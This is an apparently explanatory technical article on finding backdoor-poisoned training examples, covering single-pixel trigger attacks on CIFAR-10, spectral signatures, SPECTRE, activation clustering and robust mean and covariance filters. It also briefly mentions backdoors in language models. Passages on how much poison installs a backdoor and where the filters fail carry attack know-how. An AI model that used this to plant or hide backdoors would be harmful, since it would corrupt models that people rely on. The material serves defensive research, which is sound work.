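# Detecting backdoor poisoning with robust statistics: SPECTRE, spectral signatures and their limits

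## Backdoor poisoning and the search for poisoned examples

Backdoor poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker adds or alters a small number of training examples so that the trained model gives an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves normally. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration with a US street sign classifier that classified stop signs with a particular sticker as speed-limit signs.

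Researchers have since proposed many more defences. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers test them, analysed 183 papers from 2018 to 2025. One family of defences searches the training set for poisoned examples, using a statistical trace that these examples leave in the trained network. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) described and named this trace. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) made it easier to see by first estimating what the clean data look like, with methods that tolerate some contamination.

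### A truck labelled "deer"

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images in each class. Hayase and colleagues took pictures of trucks, set one pixel at a fixed position to a fixed colour, labelled the results "deer" and added them to the training set. The pixel is the trigger, and "deer" is the target class. With 250 of these trucks in the data, the trained network classified 92% of ordinary test images correctly. The attack success rate, which is the share of test images with the trigger that the network classified as "deer", was 89%.

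Training produces this because the network has to fit thousands of trucks labelled "truck" and 250 trucks labelled "deer", and the altered pixel is the only feature that reliably distinguishes the two groups. The network can fit all of these examples by associating the pixel with "deer".

Hayase and colleagues use the same threat model as Tran and colleagues. The attacker has the training data, knows the network's architecture and training method, and can insert examples. The defender trains the model on data from an outside source, without knowing what the trigger looks like or which class it targets. Gu and colleagues considered a stronger attacker, a hired trainer who could change the training settings or even set the network's weights by hand. Filtering the training set is little use against this attacker, who never has to hand over the altered data.

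The defender in this threat model also has no trusted clean data, although Abad and colleagues call access to a clean holdout set a standard assumption in the literature. With a few hundred deer images known to be clean, a defender could measure how representations of deer normally vary and compare everything else with that. Without them, the defender has to estimate normal variation from the contaminated data.

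A person would notice a truck labelled "deer", but checking a large data set by eye takes a lot of work, and some attacks don't use wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker takes real pictures of deer, distorts them so that they are hard for the network to classify, and adds the trigger. The network may still learn to rely on the trigger, even though the labels are correct.

Ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor either, because none of the test images carries the trigger. Tran and colleagues found that their backdoored networks scored between 92% and 93% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, while a network trained on clean data scored 92.67%. By contrast, attacks meant to degrade a model across the board usually show up in routine performance metrics, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US standards institute NIST (2025). To test for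 a backdoor directly, the defender would have to guess the trigger. Even a single-pixel trigger could be at any of 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, in any of millions of colours, and the attacker can use more than one pixel.

### How much poison

The attack needs very little poisoned data, but there is a minimum. The last column below gives Hayase and colleagues' results for the single-pixel attack with no defence, and the middle column gives percentages calculated by simple arithmetic.

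| Poisoned trucks added | Relative to the 5,000 clean deer | Share of all images labelled "deer" | Share of the whole training set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 94% |
| 250 | 5% | 4.8% | 0.5% | 89% |
| 125 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0.25% | 63% |
| 62 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.12% | 33% |
| 31 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 8% |
| 15 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

The table has three percentage columns because the literature uses all three measures. The poison fraction, ε, is most naturally the poisoned share of all examples with the target label, so 500 poisoned images out of 5,500 give 9.1%. Tran and colleagues use this definition in their theory, where a class mixes a clean distribution with weight 1 − ε and a poisoned one with weight ε. In their experiments, however, "5%" means 250 images added to 5,000. Hayase and colleagues divide the number of poisoned examples by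 the number of clean examples in the target class, so the same 500 images are 10%. A fraction r under their definition equals r/(1 + r) under the first. Abad and colleagues divide by the size of the whole data set, which gives about 1%. Papers that report 1% and 10% poisoning may therefore describe the same attack.

The raw count avoids the confusion, and it may also matter more than the percentage in determining whether an attack works. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that near-identical numbers of poisoned examples succeeded against language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on 20 times more clean data. Language models are very different from image classifiers, so the finding may not carry over, but it is still a good reason to distrust a percentage given without a count.

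### What a defender can look for

A defender who holds the training set can search it for poisoned examples. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model has to check instead whether the model contains a backdoor at all. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method for doing this, searches for small changes to the input that push the model towards a given class, and treats the smallest such change as the suspected trigger. An operator whose model is already in service can check each incoming input for a trigger. STRIP does this by mixing the input with other images and measuring the entropy, or uncertainty, of the resulting predictions. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) identifies abnormally low entropy as the sign of a trigger, because the model keeps predicting the target class whatever the rest of the picture shows.

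Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A defender can know that a model has a backdoor without knowing which 250 images caused it, and can filter incoming images without removing the backdoor. Spectral defences look for the poisoned examples. If they succeed, the defender can train a clean model, but this approach requires the complete training set and the resources to train on it twice.

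Surveys classify these filters differently. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) sorts defences by stage and puts the removal of poisoned samples before training, while Abad and colleagues list spectral signatures among defences that act during training. Both classifications have some basis, because the filter removes samples before the final training run but relies on measurements from an earlier trial run on the suspect data.

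### The defence pipeline

In the trial run, the defender trains a network on all the data, including the poison, and so produces the backdoored model that the attacker wanted. The defender uses this network only to take measurements that help find the poisoned examples.

The defender then passes every training image through the network and records the activations of one hidden layer. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, a′ = φ(Wa + b), where training sets the weights W and the biases b, and φ is a fixed non-linear function. The vector of activations an image produces at the chosen layer is its representation, h. In Hayase and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, h has 4,096 entries. Tran and colleagues found that many of the later layers worked. They reported results for the second-to-last residual unit (a block of layers near the network's output) because the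 method removed the most poisoned images there on average.

Next the defender takes all the representations for one label, gives each an outlier score and deletes the images with the highest scores. The defences differ in how they compute the score. Tran and colleagues measure how far a representation lies from the mean along the direction of greatest variance, while SPECTRE rescales the data before scoring them. Finally the defender trains a new network, from random starting weights, on the remaining images.

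Tran and colleagues tried scoring the images directly, which would save a training run, but the signal was too weak. One pixel is a tiny part of a photograph, and photographs of deer differ from one another in far larger ways. Training should strengthen the signal, because the pixel predicts the label so well that the network's later layers learn to represent it strongly. The whole approach assumes that training makes poisoned and clean examples of a class distinguishable.

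Both teams delete 1.5 times as many images as they assume are poisoned. For 250 poisoned trucks that means 375 deletions, so even a score that ranks every poisoned image first leads to the removal of 125 genuine deer, or 2.5% of the clean class. Tran and colleagues apply the rule to every class, whereas Hayase and colleagues first identify the class that looks targeted. Because the assumed amount of poison sets the number of deletions, a defender who assumes some poison will delete images even from a clean data set. A fair evaluation therefore needs a run without an attack. Abad and colleagues found that most papers do not discuss what their defence does in that case.

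### Measuring success

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, use four measures that between them cover what matters:

- the elimination rate, the share of poisoned examples that the defence removes;
- the sacrifice rate, the share of clean examples that it removes by mistake;
- the attack success rate of the retrained model, which is the share of triggered test images that this model assigns to the target class;
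- the clean accuracy of the retrained model on ordinary test images.

The elimination rate is a poor guide to the attack success rate. When Hayase and colleagues ran the method of Tran and colleagues against 500 truck images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, it removed 471 of them, and the success rate after retraining fell from 94% to 0.4%. Against 250 such images, it removed 103 and left 147, and the retrained model still classified 88% of triggered images as "deer", compared with 89% with no defence. In one of the original experiments of Tran and colleagues, with "bird" as the target class, 57 of 250 poisoned images survived the filter, yet the success rate dropped from 74% to 2%. The attack still works if enough poisoned images remain to install the backdoor, and the number needed varies from one trigger to another.

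A defense can succeed without reducing the backdoor's success rate to zero, because even a network trained on clean data may misclassify some triggered images as the target class. For one of the backdoors that Tran and colleagues aimed at "cat", a cleanly trained network assigned 8.0% of the triggered images to that class, so the 8.3% that remained after filtering and retraining is a success.

Attack success rates need to be read alongside clean accuracy, because a defence can also stop a backdoor by ruining the model. In tests by Abad and colleagues, some defences suppressed the harder triggers only by pushing clean accuracy below 10%. By their count, papers report an attack success rate for roughly 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but report clean accuracy for only about 48% and 39%, respectively.

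### Mean, covariance and whitening

Two dimensions are enough to explain the linear algebra behind the outlier scores. Suppose each representation had only two entries, so that every image labelled "deer" were a point on a map. The 5,000 clean deer images form a cloud with a standard deviation of 10 from east to west and 1 from north to south. The 250 poisoned truck images form a cloud of the same shape, centred 6 units further north.

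The mean μ of a set of points is their centre, (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n. The covariance matrix Σ is the average of (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ over all the points. For any direction v of length 1, the variance of the points along v is vᵀΣv. The principal direction is the v with the largest variance, which is the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue. For the clean deer, the variance is 100 from east to west and 1 from north to south, so the principal direction runs east–west.

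Adding the trucks, which lie 6 units to the north, raises the north–south variance of the combined set from 1 to about 2.6. The east–west variance stays at 100, so the principal direction is still east–west. Trucks and deer overlap completely along that direction, so a score based on it alone cannot detect the trucks. They would have to lie about 47 units to the north before north–south became the principal direction.

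Whitening rescales the map by replacing each point h with Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the clean deer. In this example, it divides every east–west coordinate by 10 and leaves the north–south coordinate unchanged. The clean cloud becomes round, with variance 1 in all directions, and the trucks still lie 6 units to the north. The combined set now varies most along the north–south line, with variance 2.6, so the principal direction is the one that separates the poison from the clean deer.

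Whitening works only with the covariance of the clean points. If the defender uses the covariance of all 5,250 points instead, the combined set has variance 1 in every direction by construction, and no direction stands out. A defender without trusted data has to estimate the clean covariance from a set that contains the trucks, and SPECTRE uses robust statistics to do this. Hayase and colleagues report that real data commonly behaves like the long, thin cloud, with the poison separating from the clean examples along directions of low variance rather than along the principal direction of the raw representations.

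## The spectral signature: finding poison along the direction of greatest variance

To score the n images of a class, Tran and colleagues subtract the mean representation μ from each representation hᵢ and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M. Since MᵀM/n is the covariance matrix of the class, the top right singular vector of M, v, is its principal direction, and the largest singular value s₁ gives the variance along it, s₁²/n. Each image then receives the score

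τᵢ = ⟨hᵢ − μ, v⟩²

which is its squared distance from the mean, measured only along v.

On a class with 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, Tran and colleagues compared the scores along v with two simpler scores, the length of each representation and its projection onto a random direction. The scores along v clearly separated the clean and poisoned representations. Their lengths overlapped heavily. The random direction did no better, as one would expect, since a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction that would separate the two groups.

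### When the top direction separates two groups

Why should the direction of greatest variance have anything to do with the poison? The answer is a short piece of mathematics. Let D be the distribution of clean representations in the class and W the distribution of poisoned ones, so that the whole class follows the mixture F = (1 − ε)D + εW, with ε below 1/2. Let v be the top eigenvector of the covariance of F, and μ_F its mean. D and W are ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t > 0 meets two conditions:

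- a clean representation lies further than t from μ_F along v with probability less than ε;
- a poisoned representation lies closer than t to μ_F along v with probability less than ε.

The definition, taken literally, guarantees less than Tran and colleagues conclude. They say that deleting the top-scoring share ε of the points essentially guarantees the removal of all the poison. But with 500 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, ε is 1/11, so up to 454 clean images could lie beyond the threshold and score higher than every poisoned one. A defender who deletes the 750 top-scoring images would then be sure of removing only 296 of the 500 poisoned ones. Results on real data are much better than this worst case.

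The proof that distant means make two groups separable starts from the covariance of the mixture. Let μ_D and μ_W be the means of the two groups, Σ_D and Σ_W their covariances, and Δ = μ_D − μ_W. The overall mean is (1 − ε)μ_D + εμ_W, so the clean mean lies εΔ to one side of it and the poisoned mean (1 − ε)Δ to the other. Around the overall mean, the clean points therefore have an extra spread of ε²ΔΔᵀ and the poisoned points an extra (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ. Weighting the groups by 1 − ε and ε gives

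Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

because (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)² = ε(1 − ε). The first two terms are the ordinary variation within each group. The last is the spectral signature. This variance exists only because the groups have different means, and all of it lies along Δ.

Now suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and that ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε. The next step is to show that v must point largely along Δ. Since v has the greatest variance of all directions, its variance is at least that of the direction of Δ itself, which is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². The decomposition also limits the variance along v to at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)⟨v, Δ⟩². Putting the two bounds together gives

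⟨v, Δ⟩² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)) ≥ (6 − 1/(1 − ε)) · σ²/ε

and the right-hand side is at least 4σ²/ε for every ε below 1/2. (The published lemma states only 2σ²/ε at this point, which is too little for the next step, although its working gives 4σ²/ε.) Call the gap between the two means along v g, so that g = |⟨v, Δ⟩| and g ≥ 2σ/√ε.

The last step is to choose a threshold. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity with variance σ² lies at least a distance a from its mean with probability at most σ²/a², which equals ε when a = σ/√ε. Set the threshold at a distance t = εg + σ/√ε from the overall mean. The clean mean is εg from the overall mean, so a clean point beyond t is more than σ/√ε from the clean mean, which happens with probability at most ε. The poisoned mean is (1 − ε)g from the overall mean, so a poisoned point within t is at least (1 − 2ε)g − σ/√ε from the poisoned mean. If (1 − 2ε)g ≥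 2σ/√ε, this distance is also at least σ/√ε, and the probability is again at most ε. The bound on g guarantees this condition for every ε up to about 0.05, or about 260 poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean ones.

Above that, the constant 6 is slightly too small, because the published proof omits the factor 1 − 2ε. Restoring it changes the condition to ‖Δ‖² ≥ cσ²/ε, where c = 4/(1 − 2ε)² + 1/(1 − ε), or about 7.4 at ε = 0.1. Tran and colleagues call their constants "somewhat arbitrary", and the correction hardly matters for small poison fractions.

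They also prove a finite-sample version, with the constant 10 and ε below 1/4. It needs a number of images proportional to d log n/ε, where d is the number of entries in a representation. With 4,096 entries and a few thousand images per class, real experiments probably fall well short of that. But a defender can apply the lemma directly to the recorded representations, treating them as the entire population, which removes the sample-size requirement.

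### The distance that the lemma requires

The required distance between the means is σ√(6/ε), so it grows as the poison becomes rarer. With a tenth as much poison, the required distance is about 3.2 times as large. The last column uses the corrected constant.

| Poison fraction ε | Poisoned images beside 5,000 clean ones | Distance with the constant 6 | Distance with the corrected constant |
|---|---|---|---|
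| 10% | 556 | 7.7σ | 8.6σ |
| 1% | 51 | 24.5σ | 22.7σ |
| 0.1% | 5 | 77.5σ | 70.8σ |

The bottom row has little practical importance for the single-pixel trucks labelled "deer", because even 31 of them barely produced a working backdoor. The middle row is a more realistic concern. With 62 trucks, the backdoor already worked a third of the time, and the defender has no guarantee unless the two groups are more than 20σ apart.

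Too much poison is also a problem. The factor 1 − 2ε falls to zero when half the class is poisoned, because the overall mean then lies halfway between the clean and poisoned groups. Both groups are equally far from the mean, so a score based on distance from it cannot tell them apart, even if they don't overlap.

Tamang (2026) seems to have run into this in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*. He stamped a white 3×3 patch on CIFAR-10 images from outside the target class and gave them the target label. With 500, 2,500 and 5,000 such images, the poison made up 9%, 33% and 50% of the target class. He measured the spectral score by its AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.811 to 0.545, although the backdoor trained with 5,000 poisoned images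 worked on 97% of triggered images.

Tamang has no explanation for the collapse, but it is expected from the geometry. The decline before the collapse is mostly an artefact of converting scores to percentile ranks within each class before pooling the classes. With that conversion, even a perfect ordering of the target class would reach only about 0.96 at 9% poison, 0.85 at 33% and 0.78 at 50%. The score therefore did nearly as well as it could at 9% and 33%, and failed only at 50%.

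### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments used a residual network (a standard image classifier) and pairs of source and target classes, four chosen by hand and four at random. Each trigger was a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, with a random position and colour. The table summarises all 18 backdoors, each of which Tran and colleagues tested with 250 and with 500 poisoned images.

| | 250 poisoned images ("5%") | 500 poisoned images ("10%") |
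|---|---|---|
| Attack success before filtering | 74% to 99.8% | 90% to 99.9% |
| Experiments with no poison left | 9 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Most poisoned images left in one experiment | 57 | 7 |
| Total left over all experiments | 116 of 4,500 | 19 of 9,000 |
| Attack success after retraining | 0% to 8.3% | 0% to 8.2% |

After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data, and clean accuracy stayed at its usual level. On a VGG network, an older design, 250 poisoned images often failed to install the backdoor. With 500 poisoned images, the filter left at most 23.

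The filter worked best against strong attacks. In the twelve runs where 250 poisoned images gave an attack success rate above 95%, at most one poisoned image survived the filter. In the six runs below 90%, between 1 and 57 survived. This fits the idea that a network that relies heavily on the trigger moves poisoned images further from the clean ones in its representations. A weak backdoor can therefore be harder to find than a strong one. Tran and colleagues report similar results in repeat runs where the backdoor initially reached roughly 90% success, but that doesn't tell us what happened in the other repeat runs.

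Training pipelines often flip and shift images at random, which would also move the trigger around. Even when Tran and colleagues switched this off, the poison did not stand out in the raw pixels. They also tried robust optimisation methods designed to counter attacks that lower a model's accuracy, but these could not reliably detect the poison.

### Checking the lemma against measurements

Tran and colleagues publish enough statistics to test whether the lemma's condition holds for two attacks, aeroplanes labelled "bird" and cars labelled "cat". They give the distance by which the poison shifts the class mean. This shift is ε‖Δ‖, so dividing it by ε gives the distance between the clean and poisoned means. They also give the top singular values, so the largest variance of the clean images can be calculated as s₁²/n. Everything below the first row is calculated from those numbers.

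| | Aeroplanes labelled "bird" | Cars labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the class mean | 6.194 | 7.343 |
| Distance between the means, ‖Δ‖ | 68 | 81 |
| Largest variance of the clean images, σ² | 285 | 207 |
| Distance that the lemma requires | 137 | 117 |

For the birds, the actual distance is about 6.194 × 11 = 68, and the variance is about 1,194² / 5,000 = 285. The lemma requires a distance of at least √(6 × 285 × 11) = 137, or 149 with the corrected constant, so the actual distance is about half of what it requires.

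The statistics come without a poison count, so the table assumes 500 poisoned images beside 5,000 clean ones. A count of 250 is impossible because it would imply a distance of 130, and the signature alone would then add more variance than the combined class has in any direction. The calculation also treats the singular values as those of the centred matrix M, as the paper's text describes them, although a caption attributes them to the covariance matrix. It takes σ² from the clean images only, so if the poisoned images vary more, the required distance is even larger.

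The filter works even though the condition fails. In every experiment with "bird" or "cat" as the target class and 500 poisoned images, at most 7 of those images remained after filtering. The condition is sufficient for detection but not necessary, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for distributions with far more extreme values than most real data have. Also, σ² is the largest variance in any direction, while the separation depends on how much the images vary along v.

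The two largest singular values for the clean birds are 1,194 and 1,116. With the aeroplanes added, the top three are 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The poison seems to have created a new leading direction and pushed the old ones down one place, with their singular values almost unchanged. The cats show the same pattern.

If v points exactly along Δ, the images have a standard deviation of only about 9.5 along it, compared with 16.9 in the widest direction of the clean class. The means are then about seven standard deviations apart, more than enough to separate the two groups with little overlap.

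### Activation clustering

Another early defence looks for two groups directly, without relying on a single direction. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, take the activations of the last hidden layer and reduce them to ten numbers per example with independent component analysis. They then split each class in two with k-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centres to minimise their squared distances from those centres. The reasoning is similar to that behind spectral signatures: the network assigns clean and poisoned examples to the same class for different reasons, so their activations should differ.

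K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three tests. The first compares the clusters' sizes, because clean classes in their experiments split between 50/50 and 70/30, while poisoned classes usually split close to the true proportion of poison. The second measures how well two clusters fit the data. The third is the most reliable but takes the most compute. It involves training a new network without the suspect cluster and checking how that network classifies the removed examples. It mostly assigns poisoned examples to the class they came from.

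In the original experiments on handwritten digits with 10% poison, the method classified 99.97% of examples correctly as clean or poisoned, while clustering the raw pixels managed only 58.6%. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or on film reviews with a fixed signature as the trigger. But these attacks were fairly heavy, with poison fractions between 10% and 33%. On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues could not install a backdoor with 10% poison or less.

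The method did less well in later tests. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that representations do not separate well when the trigger is as subtle as one pixel on CIFAR-10. In Tamang's tests, the method flagged 92% of 500 poisoned images and 96% of 2,500, but none of 5,000, probably because he had set it to ignore any cluster that made up more than 35% of its class. In two of his five training runs on entirely clean CIFAR-10 data, the method wrongly flagged about 1,700 and 1,500 of the 50,000 images. It flagged none in the other three runs, and he does not know why.

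### Signatures in quiet directions

The main weakness of the spectral score follows from the decomposition of Σ_F. The top direction tracks the poison only if the signature, ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², plus the ordinary variance along Δ exceeds the variance of the widest direction in the clean data. In the bird example, 500 aeroplanes add a signature of about 384 to an ordinary variance of about 90, and the total of 474 is well above the 285 of the widest clean direction. If the distance between the means stayed the same, 250 aeroplanes would give a total of about 300, only slightly above 285, and 125 would give about 200. With only 125, the top direction would track the ordinary variation among birds, and the filter would delete unusual birds instead of aeroplanes.

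Hayase and colleagues observed such a drop in one clean-label attack, where the method of Tran and colleagues removed all 250 poisoned images when there were 250, but only 1 when there were 125. Against 125 truck images with a single-pixel trigger, the attack success rate after filtering and retraining was 83%, up from 63% with no defence. Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the removal of clean images. That can't fully explain it, because deleting about 190 deer images would raise the poison fraction only from 2.4% to 2.5%. Chance differences between training runs may have contributed.

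Another experiment used a variant of the pixel attack in which half of the 250 poisoned truck images carry one trigger pixel and half carry another. Poisoned and clean images were indistinguishable in a plot of the top two principal directions. The representations varied much less in the plane that best separates the two groups, so a search for high variance misses that plane.

The lemma does not cover such cases, because the distance it requires scales with the standard deviation in the widest direction. In the two-dimensional map of deer and trucks, the trucks lay 6 units to the north, but σ is the deer's east–west standard deviation of 10, so the lemma would require a distance of 112.

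Plain k-means has the same problem in a milder form. Separating the poison from the clean images reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centres by ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Cutting a bell-shaped cloud in half across its longest axis reduces it by about 0.64 times the variance along that axis. When the second reduction is larger, k-means splits the clean images instead of separating out the poison. Hayase and colleagues tested 2-means clustering on 500, 250 and 125 poisoned truck images with a single-pixel trigger. Even when an oracle told the defender which cluster to delete from, the attack success rates after retraining were 82%, 90% and 84% respectively.

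There is some theoretical reason to think that low-variance directions also suit the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) studies regularised linear models trained on two bell-shaped classes and proves that, with squared loss, the most effective trigger lies along the direction in which the data vary least. The result concerns the inputs of a linear model, so it may not carry over to the hidden layers of a deep network. If it does, defenders should expect a good attack to leave its signature in a low-variance direction.

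An obvious response is to score the images along several leading directions instead of one. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models that summarize Python functions, where the backdoor made the model produce a fixed, reassuring sentence. With 1% of the training data poisoned, scores based on one to three directions left an average attack success rate of 98%, while scores based on 10 to 50 directions reduced it to 11%. This is consistent with a small amount of poison lying outside the first few directions. However, the filter deleted 10% or 15% of the data, at least ten times the amount of poison.

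At higher poison fractions the advantage disappeared. With 5% poison the averages were 76% for few directions and 82% for many, and with 10% they were 90% and 92%, differences well within the reported uncertainty. Le and colleagues found no setting that worked against every attack. Adding directions helps capture the poison, but it also adds the clean data's variation along each of them, and the directions with the most variance still count the most. Whitening would weight all directions equally if the defender knew the covariance of the clean data.

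## Robust estimation of a mean and a covariance

Estimating the clean covariance from a class that contains poison is a problem in robust statistics, the study of estimators that stay accurate when part of the data does not follow the assumed model. *Graduate Text in Algorithmic Aspects of Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane) traces the field to Tukey and Huber's work in the 1960s. For decades, the methods with good guarantees in high dimensions were too slow to use. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) quotes Huber's 1997 complaint that recent proposals seemed unable to handle even a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

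Two groups independently published the first efficient algorithms in 2016. SPECTRE uses a method that one of them, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, introduced in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) and made more practical in the 2017 paper. Diakonikolas and Kane wrote a textbook on the subject, *Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Cambridge University Press, 2023).

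### ε-corruption

An ε-corrupted sample starts as n points drawn from the clean distribution. An adversary inspects all of them and replaces a fraction ε (on average) with arbitrary points. The estimator receives the resulting n points with no indication of which were replaced. Huber's older model has a weaker adversary, who adds points without seeing the sample and cannot remove any.

A backdoor attacker falls between the two because they can tailor the poison to the training data but can only add images. The attacker also chooses images rather than representations, so they have less control over where the poisoned points end up than the definition allows.

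In another respect, the definition makes the defender's task look easier than it is. It assumes that the clean points are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but the network that produces the representations was trained on these same images and on the poison.

### Why simpler estimators fail

A single corrupted point can move the sample mean by any amount, because moving one of 5,000 points by a distance R moves the mean by R/5,000, and R can be arbitrarily large.

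In one dimension, the median solves this. Suppose 5% of a sample is added poison and the rest follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker does the most damage by putting all the poison on one side. The median then moves to the point q where 0.95 × Φ(q) = 0.5, and Φ(q) is the share of the bell curve below q. This gives q = 0.066, however far out the poison lies.

In d dimensions, the defender could take the median of each coordinate separately. Each median would be off by at most 0.066 standard deviations, but the same poisoned points can lie to one side in every coordinate and shift all d medians by that much. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total error is then 0.066√d, or 4.2 standard deviations for the 4,096 entries of a CIFAR-10 representation. In general, the error is of order ε√d.

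Deleting the points furthest from the centre does not remove the factor √d either. If the data have variance 1 in every direction, each coordinate adds about 1 to a point's squared distance from the centre, so a typical point lies about √d away, which is 64 when d = 4,096. An attacker can place 5% of the points 64 units out in a single direction, where they are no further from the centre than typical points but still move the mean by 0.05 × 64 = 3.2.

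Diakonikolas and colleagues review other estimators of the mean in the 2016 paper. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the sample points, also has a worst-case error of order ε√d. Tukey's median is provably robust in high dimensions, but the fastest known algorithms for computing it take time exponential in d.

### The filter

A clean point is 64 units from the centre in total but only about 1 unit along any given direction. The poison at a distance of 64 lies entirely along the attacker's direction, so it is 64 standard deviations out in that direction. The defender does not know this direction but can find it from the covariance.

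Assume for now that the clean points have variance 1 in every direction and that the attacker only adds points. If the poison moves the mean by a distance s, the poisoned points must lie s/ε from the clean mean on average, measured along the shift, because they make up only a share ε of the sample. By the same decomposition that produced the spectral signature, the variance in that direction is at least

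(1 − ε)(1 + s²/ε).

With ε = 5%, a shift of 3.2 requires a variance of about 195, where clean data have a variance of 1.

Conversely, if no direction has a variance above 1 + λ, the poison cannot have moved the mean by more than √(ε(λ + ε)/(1 − ε)). For ε = 5% and λ = 0.1, this limit is 0.09 in any number of dimensions. A defender who knows the clean covariance can therefore check the sample mean without knowing which points are poisoned.

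The filter combines this check with deletion. Below, O(x) means at most some constant times x.

1. Delete any points that are absurdly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining points, and find the direction v in which the variance differs most from 1.
3. If the difference is at most O(ε log(1/ε)), stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, find a distance along v beyond which there are far more points than clean data would have. Delete those points and return to step 2.

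In the 2017 version of step 4, the share of points beyond the cut-off must be at least four times the largest share that clean data would have there. Each round therefore deletes more poisoned points than clean ones. Such a cut-off exists as long as step 3 fails, because the poison could not have added so much variance if the tail along v were thin at every distance.

The logarithm in step 3 allows for an adversary who also removes points. Removing the most northerly 5% of a bell-shaped cloud moves its mean south by 0.11 standard deviations. It also lowers the north–south variance, which can hide some of the variance that added points create. Setting λ to O(ε log(1/ε)) in the bound above gives a final error of O(ε√log(1/ε)). This requires about d/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors.

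No method could do much better. By replacing 5% of a sample from a normal distribution, an adversary can make it look exactly like a sample from one centred 0.125 standard deviations away. No estimator can distinguish the two cases, so any estimator must be wrong by at least 0.06 standard deviations in one of them.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also give a version for clean data with much heavier tails, which assumes only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction. It draws the cut-off at random, so that a point's chance of deletion is proportional to its squared distance from the mean along v, the score that Tran and colleagues use to rank images. The filter acts only when clean points account for a small part of the variance along v, so on average it deletes at least two poisoned points for each clean one. The error rises to O(σ√ε). Ignoring constants, that is 0.22 standard deviations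 at ε = 5%, compared with 0.09 for Gaussian data. The difference matters because real representations are not Gaussian.

In simulations from 2017 with 10% contamination and 100 to 400 dimensions, the errors of the plain mean, simple pruning and the geometric median grew with the dimension. The filter's error was almost identical to that of the mean of the clean points alone.

### Filtering with quadratic polynomials

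Whitening also requires the covariance. If the mean is zero, the covariance is the average of the matrices xxᵀ, whose entries are products of two coordinates, so estimating it also means estimating a mean. Poison that changes the average of these products must also increase their variance. The covariance filter searches over weighted sums of these products, which are polynomials of degree 2, instead of the directions, or weighted sums of coordinates, that the first filter searches over.

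Diakonikolas and colleagues start by whitening the points with the current covariance estimate Σ′, so that y = Σ′^(−1/2)x. They then consider the polynomials

p(x) = (yᵀAy − tr A)/√2

where A is a symmetric matrix whose squared entries add up to 1, and tr A is the sum of its diagonal entries. If the points were Gaussian with covariance Σ′, every such polynomial would have mean 0 and variance 1. The algorithm finds the A that gives the largest variance on the actual data. This is an eigenvector problem again, but on averages of products of four coordinates. If the largest variance is at most 1 + O(ε log²(1/ε)), the algorithm returns Σ′. Otherwise, it measures each point's distance from the median value of p, deletes the points in the tail and starts again.

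Different choices of A detect different kinds of poison. With A = vvᵀ, the polynomial is large for points far out along v. Other choices detect unusual correlations between two directions, or unusual lengths.

One of the 2017 simulations placed 5% of the points exactly at the centre of a round cloud, in up to 100 dimensions. These points are not extreme in any direction, but they lower the variance in every direction by 5%. In 100 dimensions, the squared length of a clean point averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. A point at the centre has squared length 0, about seven standard deviations below the average. The polynomial with A = I/√d measures this difference in squared length.

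Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a naive implementation of their 2016 method often removed no outliers in realistic settings, so they adjusted the tail rule automatically until the filter deleted between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points.

Another difficulty was memory, which limited their covariance experiments to 100 dimensions. The matrix of four-way products has d² rows and d² columns, or 10,000 of each when d = 100. For d = 4,096, storing it in full would take more than two petabytes.

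### Joining the two estimates

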